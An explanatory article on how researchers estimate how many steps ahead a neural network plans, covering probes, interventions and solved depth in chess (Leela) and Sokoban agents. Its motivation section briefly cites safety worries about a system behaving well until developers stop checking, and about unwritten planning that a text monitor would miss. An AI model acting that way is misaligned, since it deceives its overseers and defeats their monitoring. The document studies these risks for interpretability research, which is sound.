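# Methods for estimating how many steps ahead a neural network plans

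## What does it mean for a network to plan several steps ahead?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights set by training rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Many networks choose a sequence of actions one at a time. A chess network picks a move each turn, and a language model repeatedly picks the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Engineers can make such a system look ahead by attaching a search program, which tries out moves and compares the positions they lead to. Strong chess engines normally have one. Some networks appear to look ahead without a search program. While computing the present action, they also compute later ones, which influence the present action.

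A network's *planning horizon* is the largest number of steps ahead for which its predictions affect its current choice. A network with a horizon of zero reacts only to its current input. If the horizon is four, the network's predictions about the fourth step from now affect its current choice, but any predictions about later steps do not.

A future word counts toward the horizon only if it affects the present choice. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a language model that has just read "The capital of Texas" and may already hold a representation of "Austin". Removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later. But the next word is "is", which a model can choose without any information about which city is the capital. The representation of "Austin" contributes nothing to that choice, so it does not extend the horizon.

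In another respect the definition is lenient, because a network could have a long horizon without ever weighing one plan against another. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) use "look-ahead" for the weaker property, which doesn't require comparing plans, and keep "search" for the comparison of several lines of play. In a post about the paper, Jenner imagines a network that follows one promising line, finds it bad, and falls back on some safe-looking move. Such a network looks ahead but arguably does not search.

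Researchers want to know how many steps ahead a network plans largely because of arguments in AI safety. Some of these describe a system that behaves well now to gain something much later, say after its developers have stopped checking its work. Such an argument assumes that the system represents the distant consequence. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, cite the worry that networks may learn to pursue goals through internal reasoning, and that those goals may differ from the training objective. Hanna and Ameisen point to planning that a language model never writes down, which a monitor reading its text would miss. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, an interview with Filan, Jenner said that a general method for telling whether a model plans internally would be nice to have, but that the chess work itself probably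 does little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. A short planning horizon would weaken the worry about distant incentives but not remove it, because training can instil a habit that brings a benefit much later even if the network never computes that benefit.

### Looking inside

Two of the three ways of estimating the horizon require examining the network's internal computation. An *activation* is a number that the network computes between its input and its output. A *layer* is one stage of that computation, which uses the previous stage's activations to compute new ones. A *forward pass* is one complete run from input to output, for instance from a chess position to a probability for each legal move. Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, also contain *attention heads*, which move information from one part of the input to another in amounts that depend on the input.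 A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as a future move, from the network's activations. An *intervention* changes some activations during a forward pass so that researchers can check whether the output changes.

### One puzzle, three measurements

Jenner and colleagues illustrate their study with a puzzle in which White has a single winning move, knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. Chess programmers call one move by one player a *ply*, so the knight move is the first ply, the capture the second and the rook move the third. The best line of play for both sides, here all three moves, is the *principal variation*.

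Suppose a network plays the knight move. Has it computed anything about the rook?

One measure is the *decodable horizon*, the furthest step that a probe can predict from present activations better than its controls can. The probe gets activations from the starting position only, before the knight moves, and must predict the third move. It needs controls because a probe can learn some chess during its own training. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights, where any success must come from the probe or from the raw position.

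The *causal horizon* is the furthest future step whose representation, when altered, changes the network's current action. To test for this, researchers would alter the network's representation of a rook arriving on h4, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the knight move becomes less likely. Taufeeque and colleagues combine both ideas in a formal definition. Let *z_t* be the network's internal state now, *s_k* a possible state of the game at a later time *k*, and *a_k* the action the network takes then. The network causally represents its plan if some simple model *m* satisfies *a_k* ≈ *m*(*z_t*, *s_k*), and if changing *z_t* so that *m* predicts a different plan makes the agent carry out that plan. Their test checks whether *later* actions follow the altered plan, whereas the causal horizon requires the current action to change.

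*Solved depth* is the greatest search depth at which the network still solves puzzles that a shallower search cannot solve. Measuring it requires no access to activations. A one-ply search stops after the knight move and finds no gain, and a two-ply search stops after the capture and finds a lost knight. A three-ply search finds the checkmate, so the puzzle has depth three. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) also judged planning from the outside, an approach they called behaviourist. They listed what a planner should be able to do and tested whether their agent could do it.

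If networks were tidy, the three measurements would agree. They can come apart in at least four ways.

The network might represent the rook's arrival on h4 without using it to select the move. For example, the same layers might also feed a second output that predicts who will win, and only that output might use the rook move. A probe would find the rook move, but erasing it would not change the probability of the knight move, so the decodable horizon would overstate the true one. Hanna and Ameisen give a starker example, a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, although the task requires no planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that all but one of the language models it tested have this problem. At a line break, they carry information suited to planning, but their output depends on the word before the break instead.

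The decodable horizon can also come out too short. This happens when the choice of the knight move depends on the rook move, but the network stores the rook move across several squares, in combinations that a simple classifier cannot separate. The probe then does no better than its control. Jenner encountered a related difficulty when considering probes for future board positions. A linear probe's success depends on how the experimenter encodes the future board, and two encodings that seem equally natural to a person may not be linear transformations of each other.

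The third case, a rule of thumb, has caused the most argument. A commenter on Jenner's post pointed out that the sacrifice on g6 is a stock pattern. A network could learn that the move tends to be good when the enemy king stands on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. Such a network would solve a puzzle of depth three with a horizon of zero. The commenter also argued that interventions would wrongly suggest planning, because erasing the information stored at h4 would break a rule that depends on whether h4 is available.

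Jenner replied that pattern recognition and look-ahead lie on a continuum, from a rule for one exact arrangement of pieces to a general procedure that works in any position. Jenner guessed that the chess network falls somewhere in the middle, citing attention heads that seem to help it consider future moves across a broad range of positions. The commenter proposed a sharper test: training a network both to choose moves and to identify forced checkmates, but leaving one tactical theme out of the checkmate training. If the network looks ahead, it should still identify checkmates that use that theme, because it can follow its own good moves through to checkmate.

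The commenter's objection is strong against crude interventions. Erasing all of a network's information about h4 removes both its prediction that a rook will move there and facts about the current board, such as that nothing guards the square. Only the prediction counts toward the planning horizon. The causal horizon is therefore only as reliable as the experimenter's reasons to believe that the intervention changed a represented future move and little else.

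In the last case, the network computes the whole line, including the checkmate, but plays a quieter move. A test that measures depth by which puzzles the network solves records a failure, even though the network's planning horizon reached the end of the puzzle. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports thousands of positions in which a chess network's middle layers favour the right move but its final output does not.

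### Counting steps

Papers have reported different numbers for the same result because they count steps slightly differently. Chess players count a move by each side as one, so they call the knight puzzle a mate in two. Jenner and colleagues say that their probe predicts a move two turns ahead, meaning the third move. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes that finding as look-ahead of up to three ply. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, followed the same network to the seventh move and wrote of "seven moves ahead", although the seventh move is six after the first. It is safest to identify a move by its place in the line, counting the present move as the first. The third move is then two plies ahead, and the seventh is six. Solved depth includes the present move, so a puzzle of depth three corresponds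 to a horizon of two.

Planning depth is much harder to compare between domains. Taufeeque and colleagues could read box movements up to 50 steps ahead, with over 90% accuracy, from a network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban. This does not mean that the network plans eight times as far as the chess network, because a step is different in each game. A step in Sokoban is a move to a neighbouring square, there is no opponent, and a long walk down a corridor may involve only one real decision. In chess, every second ply belongs to an opponent, who often has dozens of legal replies. In text, grammar or spelling determines many tokens in advance. A reasoning step, meaning a line or so of working that a language model writes out before answering, takes many tokens and forward passes, and the model can reread the result instead of predicting it internally.

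Even a horizon measured in a single unit, such as tokens, can mislead, because it depends on the task as well as the model. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information a model's computation before it writes anything contains about its later tokens. On text from a formal grammar, that information decays steadily with distance, while in a path-finding task it stays comparatively high for later positions on the path. None of these units measures the length of task that a system can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* expresses that length in human working time.

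### Lower and upper bounds

A *lower bound* on the horizon is a number that the horizon cannot fall below, and an *upper bound* is a number that it cannot exceed. If altering the network's representation of the rook move makes the knight move less likely, and the alteration changed nothing else, then the horizon is at least two plies. This result doesn't show whether the fifth move has any influence. An upper bound is much harder to establish, because it requires ruling out any influence from any later step. A probe or an intervention that finds nothing shows only that one method found nothing in one set of positions. This is a problem for the safety arguments, where only an upper bound would be reassuring.

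Published estimates of how far ahead a network plans also tend to reflect how far ahead researchers tested. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* notes that in earlier probing work, experimenters chose in advance how many tokens ahead to look. In chess, Jenner and colleagues concentrated on the third move. Cruz then tested the fifth and seventh moves in the same network, and the apparent horizon grew from two plies to six.

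The horizon also varies between positions. Jenner told Filan that the interventions have no effect on some puzzles, even after heavy filtering. Since the horizon is defined as the *largest* number of steps, an average over many positions can be well below it, and a modest number of clear cases is enough to establish a lower bound.

### Leela Chess Zero

Most of the chess evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero (Leela), which Sandmann and colleagues describe as the strongest neural chess engine available. The full engine combines a network with a tree search. The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which predicts the result of the game. To study look-ahead, researchers turn off the search and use the policy from a single forward pass. Leela still plays well this way. A bot using only the policy of a slightly smaller version has reached ratings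 above 2600 on the website Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2 language model. It treats the 64 squares of the chessboard as a language model treats tokens, so each square has its own activations at every layer, and the 24 attention heads in each layer can pass information between any two squares. It scores a move using only the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. So Jenner and colleagues guessed that if the network represents a future rook move to h4, that information may well be in the activations for h4.

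For each position, Leela's policy was trained to match how often a tree search, guided by an earlier network, had visited each move. This training rewards any internal shortcut that does part of the search's work, because the network has to reproduce the search's conclusions in one pass. The original network also took earlier board positions as input. Jenner and colleagues wanted to alter positions, and altering a single board is much easier than inventing a plausible altered history, so they retrained the network slightly to work without the earlier positions. This did not make it weaker.

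Their main test set began as 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move, an annotated principal variation and at least three plies. Three filters cut it down:

- A much weaker network, with only 390,000 parameters, had to give every one of the player's correct moves a probability of 10% or less.
- Leela had to give each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the third move would not depend on which of several good replies Black chose.

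About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, met the criteria. The authors chose the thresholds by looking over a few puzzles and did not tune them on their experimental results. Sandmann and colleagues applied the same criteria and got 23,601 puzzles.

The filters make look-ahead easier to find, but they also limit the results to hard tactical positions that Leela gets right. Jenner's impression is that the same mechanisms are much rarer in random positions. Sacrifices are also over-represented. The opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. The principal variations usually contain two moves by the player, sometimes three and rarely more, so the set is of little use for studying look-ahead beyond the fifth move. Cruz used a separate collection of about 2,200 seven-move puzzles to go further.

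### Sokoban and the DRC agent

The other much-studied network plays Sokoban. The board is an 8 by 8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets, and the player has to get every box onto a target. At each step the player moves up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Researchers use the game to test planning because one bad push early on can make the level impossible many steps before anything looks wrong.

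Guez and colleagues at DeepMind designed the network and named it DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. It learns from reward alone, with no built-in model of the game and no search procedure. It has three recurrent layers, which keep a memory and update it. The whole stack runs three times before each action, for nine layer computations in sequence. Each run is called a *tick*. The memory then carries over to the next action. The memory is laid out like the board, with a set of activations for each square, so researchers can look for a plan square by square, much as they do in Leela. After a billion steps of training, the original DRC agent solved 99% of the test levels in the easiest grade.

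Leela starts from scratch in every position, whereas a DRC agent can begin a plan at one time step and extend it at the next, so the DRC agent's horizon may depend on when researchers measure it. To let the agent compute more before acting, researchers hold it still for extra time steps, called *thinking steps*. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7%, and that the plan they could read from the network grew longer and more accurate during those steps. Bush and colleagues separately trained an agent of the same design and also saw its plan improve over five thinking steps. Their agent received a symbolic description of each square, while Taufeeque and colleagues' agent received a small colour image, so a figure for one agent may not apply exactly to the other.

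## How are future moves read from a network's activations?

A probing experiment matches what a network computed at one moment with what happened later. For the knight puzzle, a researcher runs Leela once on the starting position, saves the activations, and notes that a rook will land on h4 two plies later. A single position would prove nothing, so the researcher collects thousands of such pairs and trains a small classifier to predict the square from the activations. The full procedure has five steps:

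1. Run the network on many positions and record its activations, usually after every layer.
2. Label each recording with the later event of interest, such as the third move's *target square*, the square where the moving piece lands.
3. Train a probe to predict the label from the activations, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
4. Test the probe on positions that it did not see in training, and compare it with a control, such as a probe trained on a network with random weights.
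5. Repeat all this with a new probe for each layer and each distance into the future.

This gives an accuracy for every layer and distance. Accuracy usually falls as distance increases, and the decodable horizon is the longest distance at which it is above the control's.

In Sokoban, researchers get the labels by letting the agent finish the level and recording what it did. In chess, they take the labels from the puzzle's annotated principal variation, which is the best line but not necessarily the one the network has computed. If Leela were following another line, a probe trained on the best line could fail even though the network was looking ahead. This is partly why Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves.

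### The linear probe

The simplest probe is linear. Let *g* be the list of activations that the probe receives, and let *k* be one of the possible labels. The probe has a list of weights *w_k* for each label, and Bush and colleagues write its score for that label as

*l_k* = *w_k* · *g*

The dot means the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results to get a score. Some versions also add a constant to each score. The probe predicts the label with the highest score. To get probabilities, researchers apply the *softmax* function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores.

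Researchers like this probe because it is simple. It can weigh activations against one another, but it can't follow a chain of chess reasoning, such as "if the pawn takes the knight, the h-file opens". So if it can read a future move from the activations, the network has probably already done most of that reasoning.

### The third move in chess

Jenner and colleagues needed a slightly different probe because they wanted to know which of 64 squares the third move would land on. They modeled it on an attention head in Leela's twelfth layer that often connects the first move's target square to the third's. An attention head computes how strongly to connect two squares by multiplying their activations by learned matrices and comparing the results. The team's *bilinear probe* makes the same kind of comparison with matrices trained from scratch.

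Let *h_y* be the 768 activations on square *y* after a given layer, and let *t1* be the target square of the first move, which the researchers read from Leela's output. The probe's score for square *y* is

score(*y*) = (*U h_y*) · (*V h_t1*) + *c*

The matrices *U* and *V* each reduce 768 activations to 32 numbers. The dot product measures how well the two lists match, and *c* is a learned constant. A softmax over all 64 squares then gives the probability that the third move lands on each one. In the knight puzzle, *t1* is g6, and the probe is right if h4 gets the highest score. A second probe of the same form uses the predicted target to predict which square the piece comes from, here d4.

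The probe's two matrices contain about 49,000 weights, fewer than one for every 2,000 weights in Leela. Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of their 22,500 puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy for the target square mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% (±1 percentage point) after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15% (±2 points) on a copy of Leela with random weights.

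The probe reaches 15% without any help from Leela's training, while picking one of 64 squares at random would be right less than 2% of the time. The 77-point gap between 15% and 92% is therefore better evidence than the 92% alone, because it shows that training made the third move far easier to read than it is in a scrambled copy of the position.

The 92% figure does not mean that Leela represents the third move in 92% of chess positions. The probe receives the location of the first move, so it only has to predict how the line continues. The filters also removed puzzles in which the third move depends on the opponent's choice of reply. Even among the remaining puzzles, Jenner and colleagues got weaker results when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move.

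A probe can find a line of moves even if the network does not play it. Sandmann and colleagues could decode the third move in a set of 8,648 puzzles that Leela solves in its middle layers but not in its output.

Some newer chess models can draw their predicted moves, which can then be read without a probe. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned image and video generators on up to three million puzzles. Given a picture of a board, the model marks the piece to move in blue and its destination in red. The image version finds the best move in 56% of unseen puzzles, without search or written rules. The video version draws up to eight plies, including the opponent's replies, and the researchers read each move from the generated frames. With the same training budget, a model that predicts several moves together is more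 accurate on the first move. However, the drawn moves are outputs and do not show what the image version represents internally when it draws only one move.

### The fifth and seventh moves

Cruz applied the bilinear probe to later moves in the same network. In longer lines, pieces often land on the same square more than once. If the third and seventh moves share a target, a probe could predict the seventh correctly by decoding the third. Cruz therefore sorted puzzles by their pattern of target squares, numbering the squares in order of first appearance. In the pattern 1123456, the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed, and every later move goes to a new square.

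For this pattern, the probe was less accurate on more distant moves. On the seventh move, it did only slightly better than its control on a random network. Cruz concluded that the seventh move, six plies after the present one, is probably near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

The decline may partly reflect the data. Seven-move puzzles are scarce, so Cruz relaxed the filters to keep enough of them. The relaxed filters required Leela to give at least 50% probability to each of the first three moves only, and they no longer required the reply to be obvious to the weaker network. In some of these puzzles, Leela may have computed a line that differs from the annotated one after the third move. The probe would then be marked wrong even if it had read Leela's line correctly. A low score at the seventh move is therefore weak evidence that Leela doesn't compute that far ahead.

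The curve was less regular for five-move puzzles in which every move has a different target. Probes could read both the player's moves and the opponent's, generally best around layer 13. The fourth move, which belongs to the opponent, was harder to predict than the fifth, so a horizon defined by the first failure could stop at the third move while the fifth was still readable. The decodable horizon is instead the *furthest* readable step, even if the probe fails at an earlier one.

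Cruz also found that future moves become much harder to read at the last layer, probably because the network has to output only the present move. Researchers therefore usually report the score from the best layer. This slightly favours the probe unless the control is also scored at its best layer, because the highest of 15 scores is partly due to luck.

### Labelling squares in Sokoban

In chess, it is natural to ask about the third or fifth move. For Sokoban, Bush and colleagues instead asked what would happen at each square of the board, and they gave every square two labels.

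*Agent approach direction* is the side from which the agent will next step onto the square. *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Each label has five values: up, down, left, right and never, which means the event won't happen again before the level ends. The labels change during the game. For example, a square's approach label becomes "never" once the agent has stepped onto it for the last time.

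These labels suit the DRC agent's memory, which is laid out like the board and holds 32 activations for each square at each layer. A *1x1 probe* predicts a square's label from that square's 32 activations alone, so with five possible labels it has 5 × 32 = 160 weights. A *3x3 probe* also uses the activations of the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000, which contained 25,700 time steps, or about 1.6 million labelled squares.

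Accuracy would be misleading here because most squares are labeled "never". When predicting box pushes, a probe given only the raw contents of one square predicted "never" almost everywhere, and 93% of those predictions were correct, even though it had learned almost nothing about where the boxes would go. Bush and colleagues therefore used the *macro F1* score, which averages the F1 scores of the five labels equally, so "never" counts for only a fifth of the result. A label's F1 score is high only when both its *precision* (how often the probe is right when it predicts that label) and its *recall* (the share of true cases it finds) are high.

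The averages below come from the F1 scores that Bush and colleagues give for each label. In the last column, a probe of the same width received the raw board instead of activations.

| Label | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 1x1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 3x3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | 1x1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
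| Box push direction | 3x3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Widening the probe from one square to nine roughly doubles its score on the raw board but adds little to its score on activations. Bush and colleagues infer that the agent stores its plan for a square at that square rather than spreading it over the neighbours. They also tried a simpler label that recorded only whether the agent would return to a square. This label was only slightly easier to predict, so the activations also contain most of the information about direction.

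The 1x1 comparison somewhat favors the activations. A raw-board probe for one square receives only that square's contents, such as a wall or a box, while the activations at the same square already combine information from much of the board. The 3x3 comparison is a little fairer, and the gap is still large, at more than 0.4 for both labels.

However, a high F1 score does not measure the planning horizon. The label records what will next happen on a square but not when, so the score mixes squares that the agent will reach in two steps with squares that it will reach in forty. Bush and colleagues also trained *offset probes*, which predict the action exactly *n* steps ahead, but these barely outperformed probes on the raw board, more because of the label than because of the agent's plan. To get a horizon from square-level labels, researchers have to sort the predictions by how many steps passed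 before the event happened.

### Channels that store the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this sorting without a trained probe in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Each of a DRC agent's three layers has 32 activations for every square of the board. Taking the same activation on every square gives a map of the board, called a *channel*. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by eye.

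Many channels could be read directly. In a "box down" channel, for instance, activation is high at the squares from which the agent will later push a box down. Taufeeque and colleagues found 20 channels for box movements, 10 for the agent's own movements and 29 that combine several directions. They call these 59 the *path channels*. The remaining 37 hold the immediate next action, the locations of objects such as targets, or nothing the researchers could identify.

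They checked these labels by predicting each channel's activations from features of the board and of future movements, the reverse of a usual probe, which predicts the future from the activations. For the box-movement channels, the predicted and actual activations had a correlation of about 66%. Without the future-movement features, the correlation was below 20% for every channel, so the channels contain much more than a description of the current board.

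The researchers measured how far ahead each channel could predict movements by testing it at different numbers of steps. They scored each channel by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which here is the probability that the channel is more active in a randomly chosen case where the movement happens than in a randomly chosen case where it does not. A channel with no predictive value scores 0.5, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

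The path channels fell into two groups. *Short-term channels* had high scores for movements up to about 10 steps ahead. *Long-term channels* had high scores for later movements, up to the end of the episode, a range the researchers put at roughly 10 to 50 steps. A few other channels predicted the agent's next action almost perfectly but not later ones.

Having both short-term and long-term channels lets the agent store two plans for the same square, which a single set of arrows could not do. Suppose one box must move right across a square now, and another must move down across it twenty steps later. A short-term channel holds the first push while a long-term channel holds the second. Once the first box has passed, the second push moves into a short-term channel.

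Square-level probes can miss the second crossing because their labels record only the *next* event on each square. The second crossing does not appear in the labels until the first is over, so the probe is not trained to detect the later push, although the network may already represent it. In crowded levels, the labels can therefore omit some of the most distant parts of a plan.

### Turning a curve into a horizon

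Suppose that *A*(*n*) is a probe's accuracy at distance *n* and *C*(*n*) is its control's. An experimenter who requires a margin of *d* can define the decodable horizon as the largest *n* for which

*A*(*n*) − *C*(*n*) > *d*

Raising *d* can only shorten the horizon or leave it unchanged. The network has not changed, but the reported number has.

Many researchers set no fixed margin and instead test whether the gap is larger than statistical error would explain. The measured horizon then depends on the size of the test set. For an accuracy near 15%, like the one Jenner and colleagues got from the random network, two standard errors come to about 0.9 percentage points with their roughly 6,750 test puzzles, but about 7 points with 100 puzzles. A true advantage of three points would be clear in the larger set but too small to detect reliably in the smaller one. The problem is worse for distant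 moves, because long puzzles are rare.

Language models provide a simple example of this rule. *Where's the Plan?* trained a linear probe for each layer and each distance to predict later tokens in general text, and compared the probes with a *unigram* model, which uses only how common each token is. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the probes' margin of error overlapped the baseline in every layer of all three models. Under this rule, the decodable horizon for ordinary text is less than eight tokens. A larger test set might lengthen that estimate, and a better baseline, such as one that used the previous few words, might shorten it.

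The choice of score can matter even more. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it navigates with four possible actions per step. Each probe had to predict the next *N* actions, and the chance of guessing them all correctly is 0.25 to the power *N*. The first three numeric columns below are published results or are calculated from them. The last converts whole-sequence accuracy into accuracy per action, assuming for simplicity that the probe's errors are independent.

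| Actions to predict | Whole sequence right | Chance | Times better than chance | Implied accuracy per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 25% | 2.7 | 66% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 0.1% | 75 | 59% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 0.02% | 205 | 61% |
| 7 | 3.8% | 0.006% | 620 | 63% |

With the same probes, an experimenter who required 10% accuracy would stop before the fifth action, but one who required only better-than-chance accuracy would reach the seventh, six steps after the present action. The ratio of accuracy to chance rises with distance, while the implied accuracy per action hardly changes.

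The chance level is also a weak baseline. If the agent kept its previous direction four times out of five, picking one direction at random and repeating it seven times would get all seven moves right about 6.6% of the time, which is more than the probe's 3.8%. Without knowing how repetitive the paths are, a reader can't tell how much of the seven-step result reflects a plan.

Probe results also depend on when the activations are recorded. For sequences of up to four actions, the best probe used activations from after the model had written out its reasoning, while for longer sequences it used activations from before. Recording at only one of these points could therefore change the estimated horizon for the same model and task.

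Sometimes the curve of probe accuracy against distance gives no usable estimate of the planning horizon. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, probes were clearly better than random only for the immediate next token, and their accuracy barely changed with distance after that. Applying a cutoff mechanically would give a horizon of zero. The researchers instead treated the probe results as inconclusive, since even a flexible probe can miss information that is present, and turned to their measure of shared information.

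Taufeeque and colleagues wrote an automatic test to look for path channels in four other independently trained agents. The test accepted a channel only if its AUC was above 0.95. Across all five agents, it found an average of about 27 channels for boxes and 7 for the agent's own movements, though these counts depend on the cut-off. The test agreed only moderately with the labels the researchers had assigned by hand in the original agent, with an F1 score of 74%.

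When the event is rare, a channel can also have an AUC of 0.95 even though most of its flags are wrong. Suppose a push happens in one case out of a hundred, and a channel flags 90% of the pushes and 5% of everything else. Its AUC could well be 0.95, but only about 15% of its flags would be correct. At the same distance, the channel could therefore pass a test based on AUC and fail one based on precision.

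For the long-term channels, though, scores stay high until the episode ends, so no cut-off can mark the limit of the horizon. The range of 10 to 50 steps reflects the length of the levels and the distances that the researchers tested. Tests on larger levels might find a longer horizon, or they might find that the plan fades out before it reaches the target.

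## When does a probe report the wrong horizon?

A probe can make the decodable horizon too long by predicting a future move that the network never computed, or too short by missing one that the network did compute.

### Futures that need no plan

Sokoban has no opponent and no randomness, so the current board and the agent's way of choosing actions determine the rest of a level. Let *s* be the current state (the board plus the agent's memory), *π* the policy that maps a state to an action, and *T* the function that maps a state and an action to the next state. The next action is *π*(*s*), the one after it is *π*(*T*(*s*, *π*(*s*))), and so on until the level ends. A probe that had learned both *π* and *T* could predict an action fifty steps ahead, even if the network had computed only its next step. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control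 Tasks* that if the activations preserve everything about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

A linear probe cannot simulate a game, but it can predict some future moves without simulation. An agent halfway down a corridor will almost certainly keep walking, and a probe can learn this from the walls alone, whether the agent has planned its route or chooses each step afresh. The estimated horizon can then be too long. An experimenter could check for this by scoring the steps at which the agent turns separately from those at which it goes straight on.

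*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) uses probes to predict the length of a model's written reasoning from activations at its start. On most tasks, the predictions correlated poorly with the true length. The correlation was high on two tasks, Parity and Subsum, but in both the length of the reasoning is roughly proportional to the length of the input, which the model has already processed. The probes may therefore have picked up input length rather than a plan for the whole solution.

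### What each control rules out

Jenner and colleagues used a randomly initialised network as a control, which shows how well a probe can do when the network itself is untrained. Cruz found that probes on a random network did notably better on the first and second moves than on later ones, so each future move needs its own control.

Comparing the trained network with a random one does not fully isolate look-ahead, because training also makes facts about the *present* easier for a probe to read. A trained chess network may well compute which pieces are undefended or pinned, and a probe could combine those facts into a good guess about the third move. The random network computes none of them. The 77-point gap that Jenner and colleagues found could therefore partly reflect such guesses as well as real look-ahead, although their probe is too simple to do much combining.

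Giving the probe the raw observation instead tests whether a probe of the same form could predict the future from the input alone. This baseline has the same gap, and can also be too easy to beat if the probe receives only a small part of the board. Bush and colleagues addressed the second problem by widening their square-level probes to 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 patches. As with the 3 by 3 patches, the extra squares mainly helped the raw-board probes.

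Razlighi and colleagues used stronger controls on their image-generating chess model. They trained probes on 20,000 puzzles to find the squares of the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up, leaving out squares that earlier moves had used. One control received a detailed description of the board, with the pieces in a wide window around each square. A second also received the true first move. A third received activations from the image model before its chess training. They scored each probe by average precision, which is 100% when the probe ranks the correct squares above all others.

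| Probe's input | Opponent's reply | Player's follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Board description | 32.1% | 38.0% |
| Board description and true first move | 40.9% | 41.4% |
| Activations before chess training | 39.2% | 39.0% |
| Activations after chess training | 47.8% | 47.1% |

A probe on the trained model's activations predicts the reply 45 points better than chance and 7 points better than the best control. The 95% interval for the 7-point gain is 6.0 to 7.9 points, so the chess training added information about the future. But a linear probe that didn't use the trained model achieved most of the score.

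Hewitt and Liang's *control tasks* test for a different problem, memorisation by the probe. Their probes used activations from the language model ELMo to label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. ELMo was not trained to compute these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

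A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real labels, but the larger one could have done nearly as well by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy on the random labels to 80.6% but barely lowered it on the real ones.

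A network may contain the information even when a probe's selectivity is low. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats low selectivity as a sign that researchers cannot tell where the probe's success came from. Low selectivity can also reflect the activations more than the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that other tests had rated the most selective scored 74% on random labels, which would have made it the least selective. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations cannot help with a random task. If activations make each word's identity easy to read, memorising a label for each word becomes easy too.

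A more important limitation for planning is that a probe can be highly selective without detecting a plan. For example, a probe that has learned that agents in corridors keep walking will be highly selective, because it will do well on real future actions and badly on random labels. Control tasks rule out memorisation, but they don't rule out the probe inferring future actions from the present board.

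Some newer control tasks test whether a probe only detects how far along a sequence the network is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising early states. One control therefore gives all states at the same position in the reasoning a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes still beat the shuffled control by 0.28 on average for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A Sokoban experimenter could do the same by shuffling labels among boards with the same number of steps left.

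### Planning and non-planning agents

If probes detect plans, they should work better on agents that plan than on agents that don't. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested this with four Sokoban agents in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. MuZero plans with a tree search in a learned model of the game. Thinker also has a learned model but learns how to use it. They classed the third, a DRC agent, as planning implicitly, and the fourth, IMPALA, was their example of an agent that does not plan.

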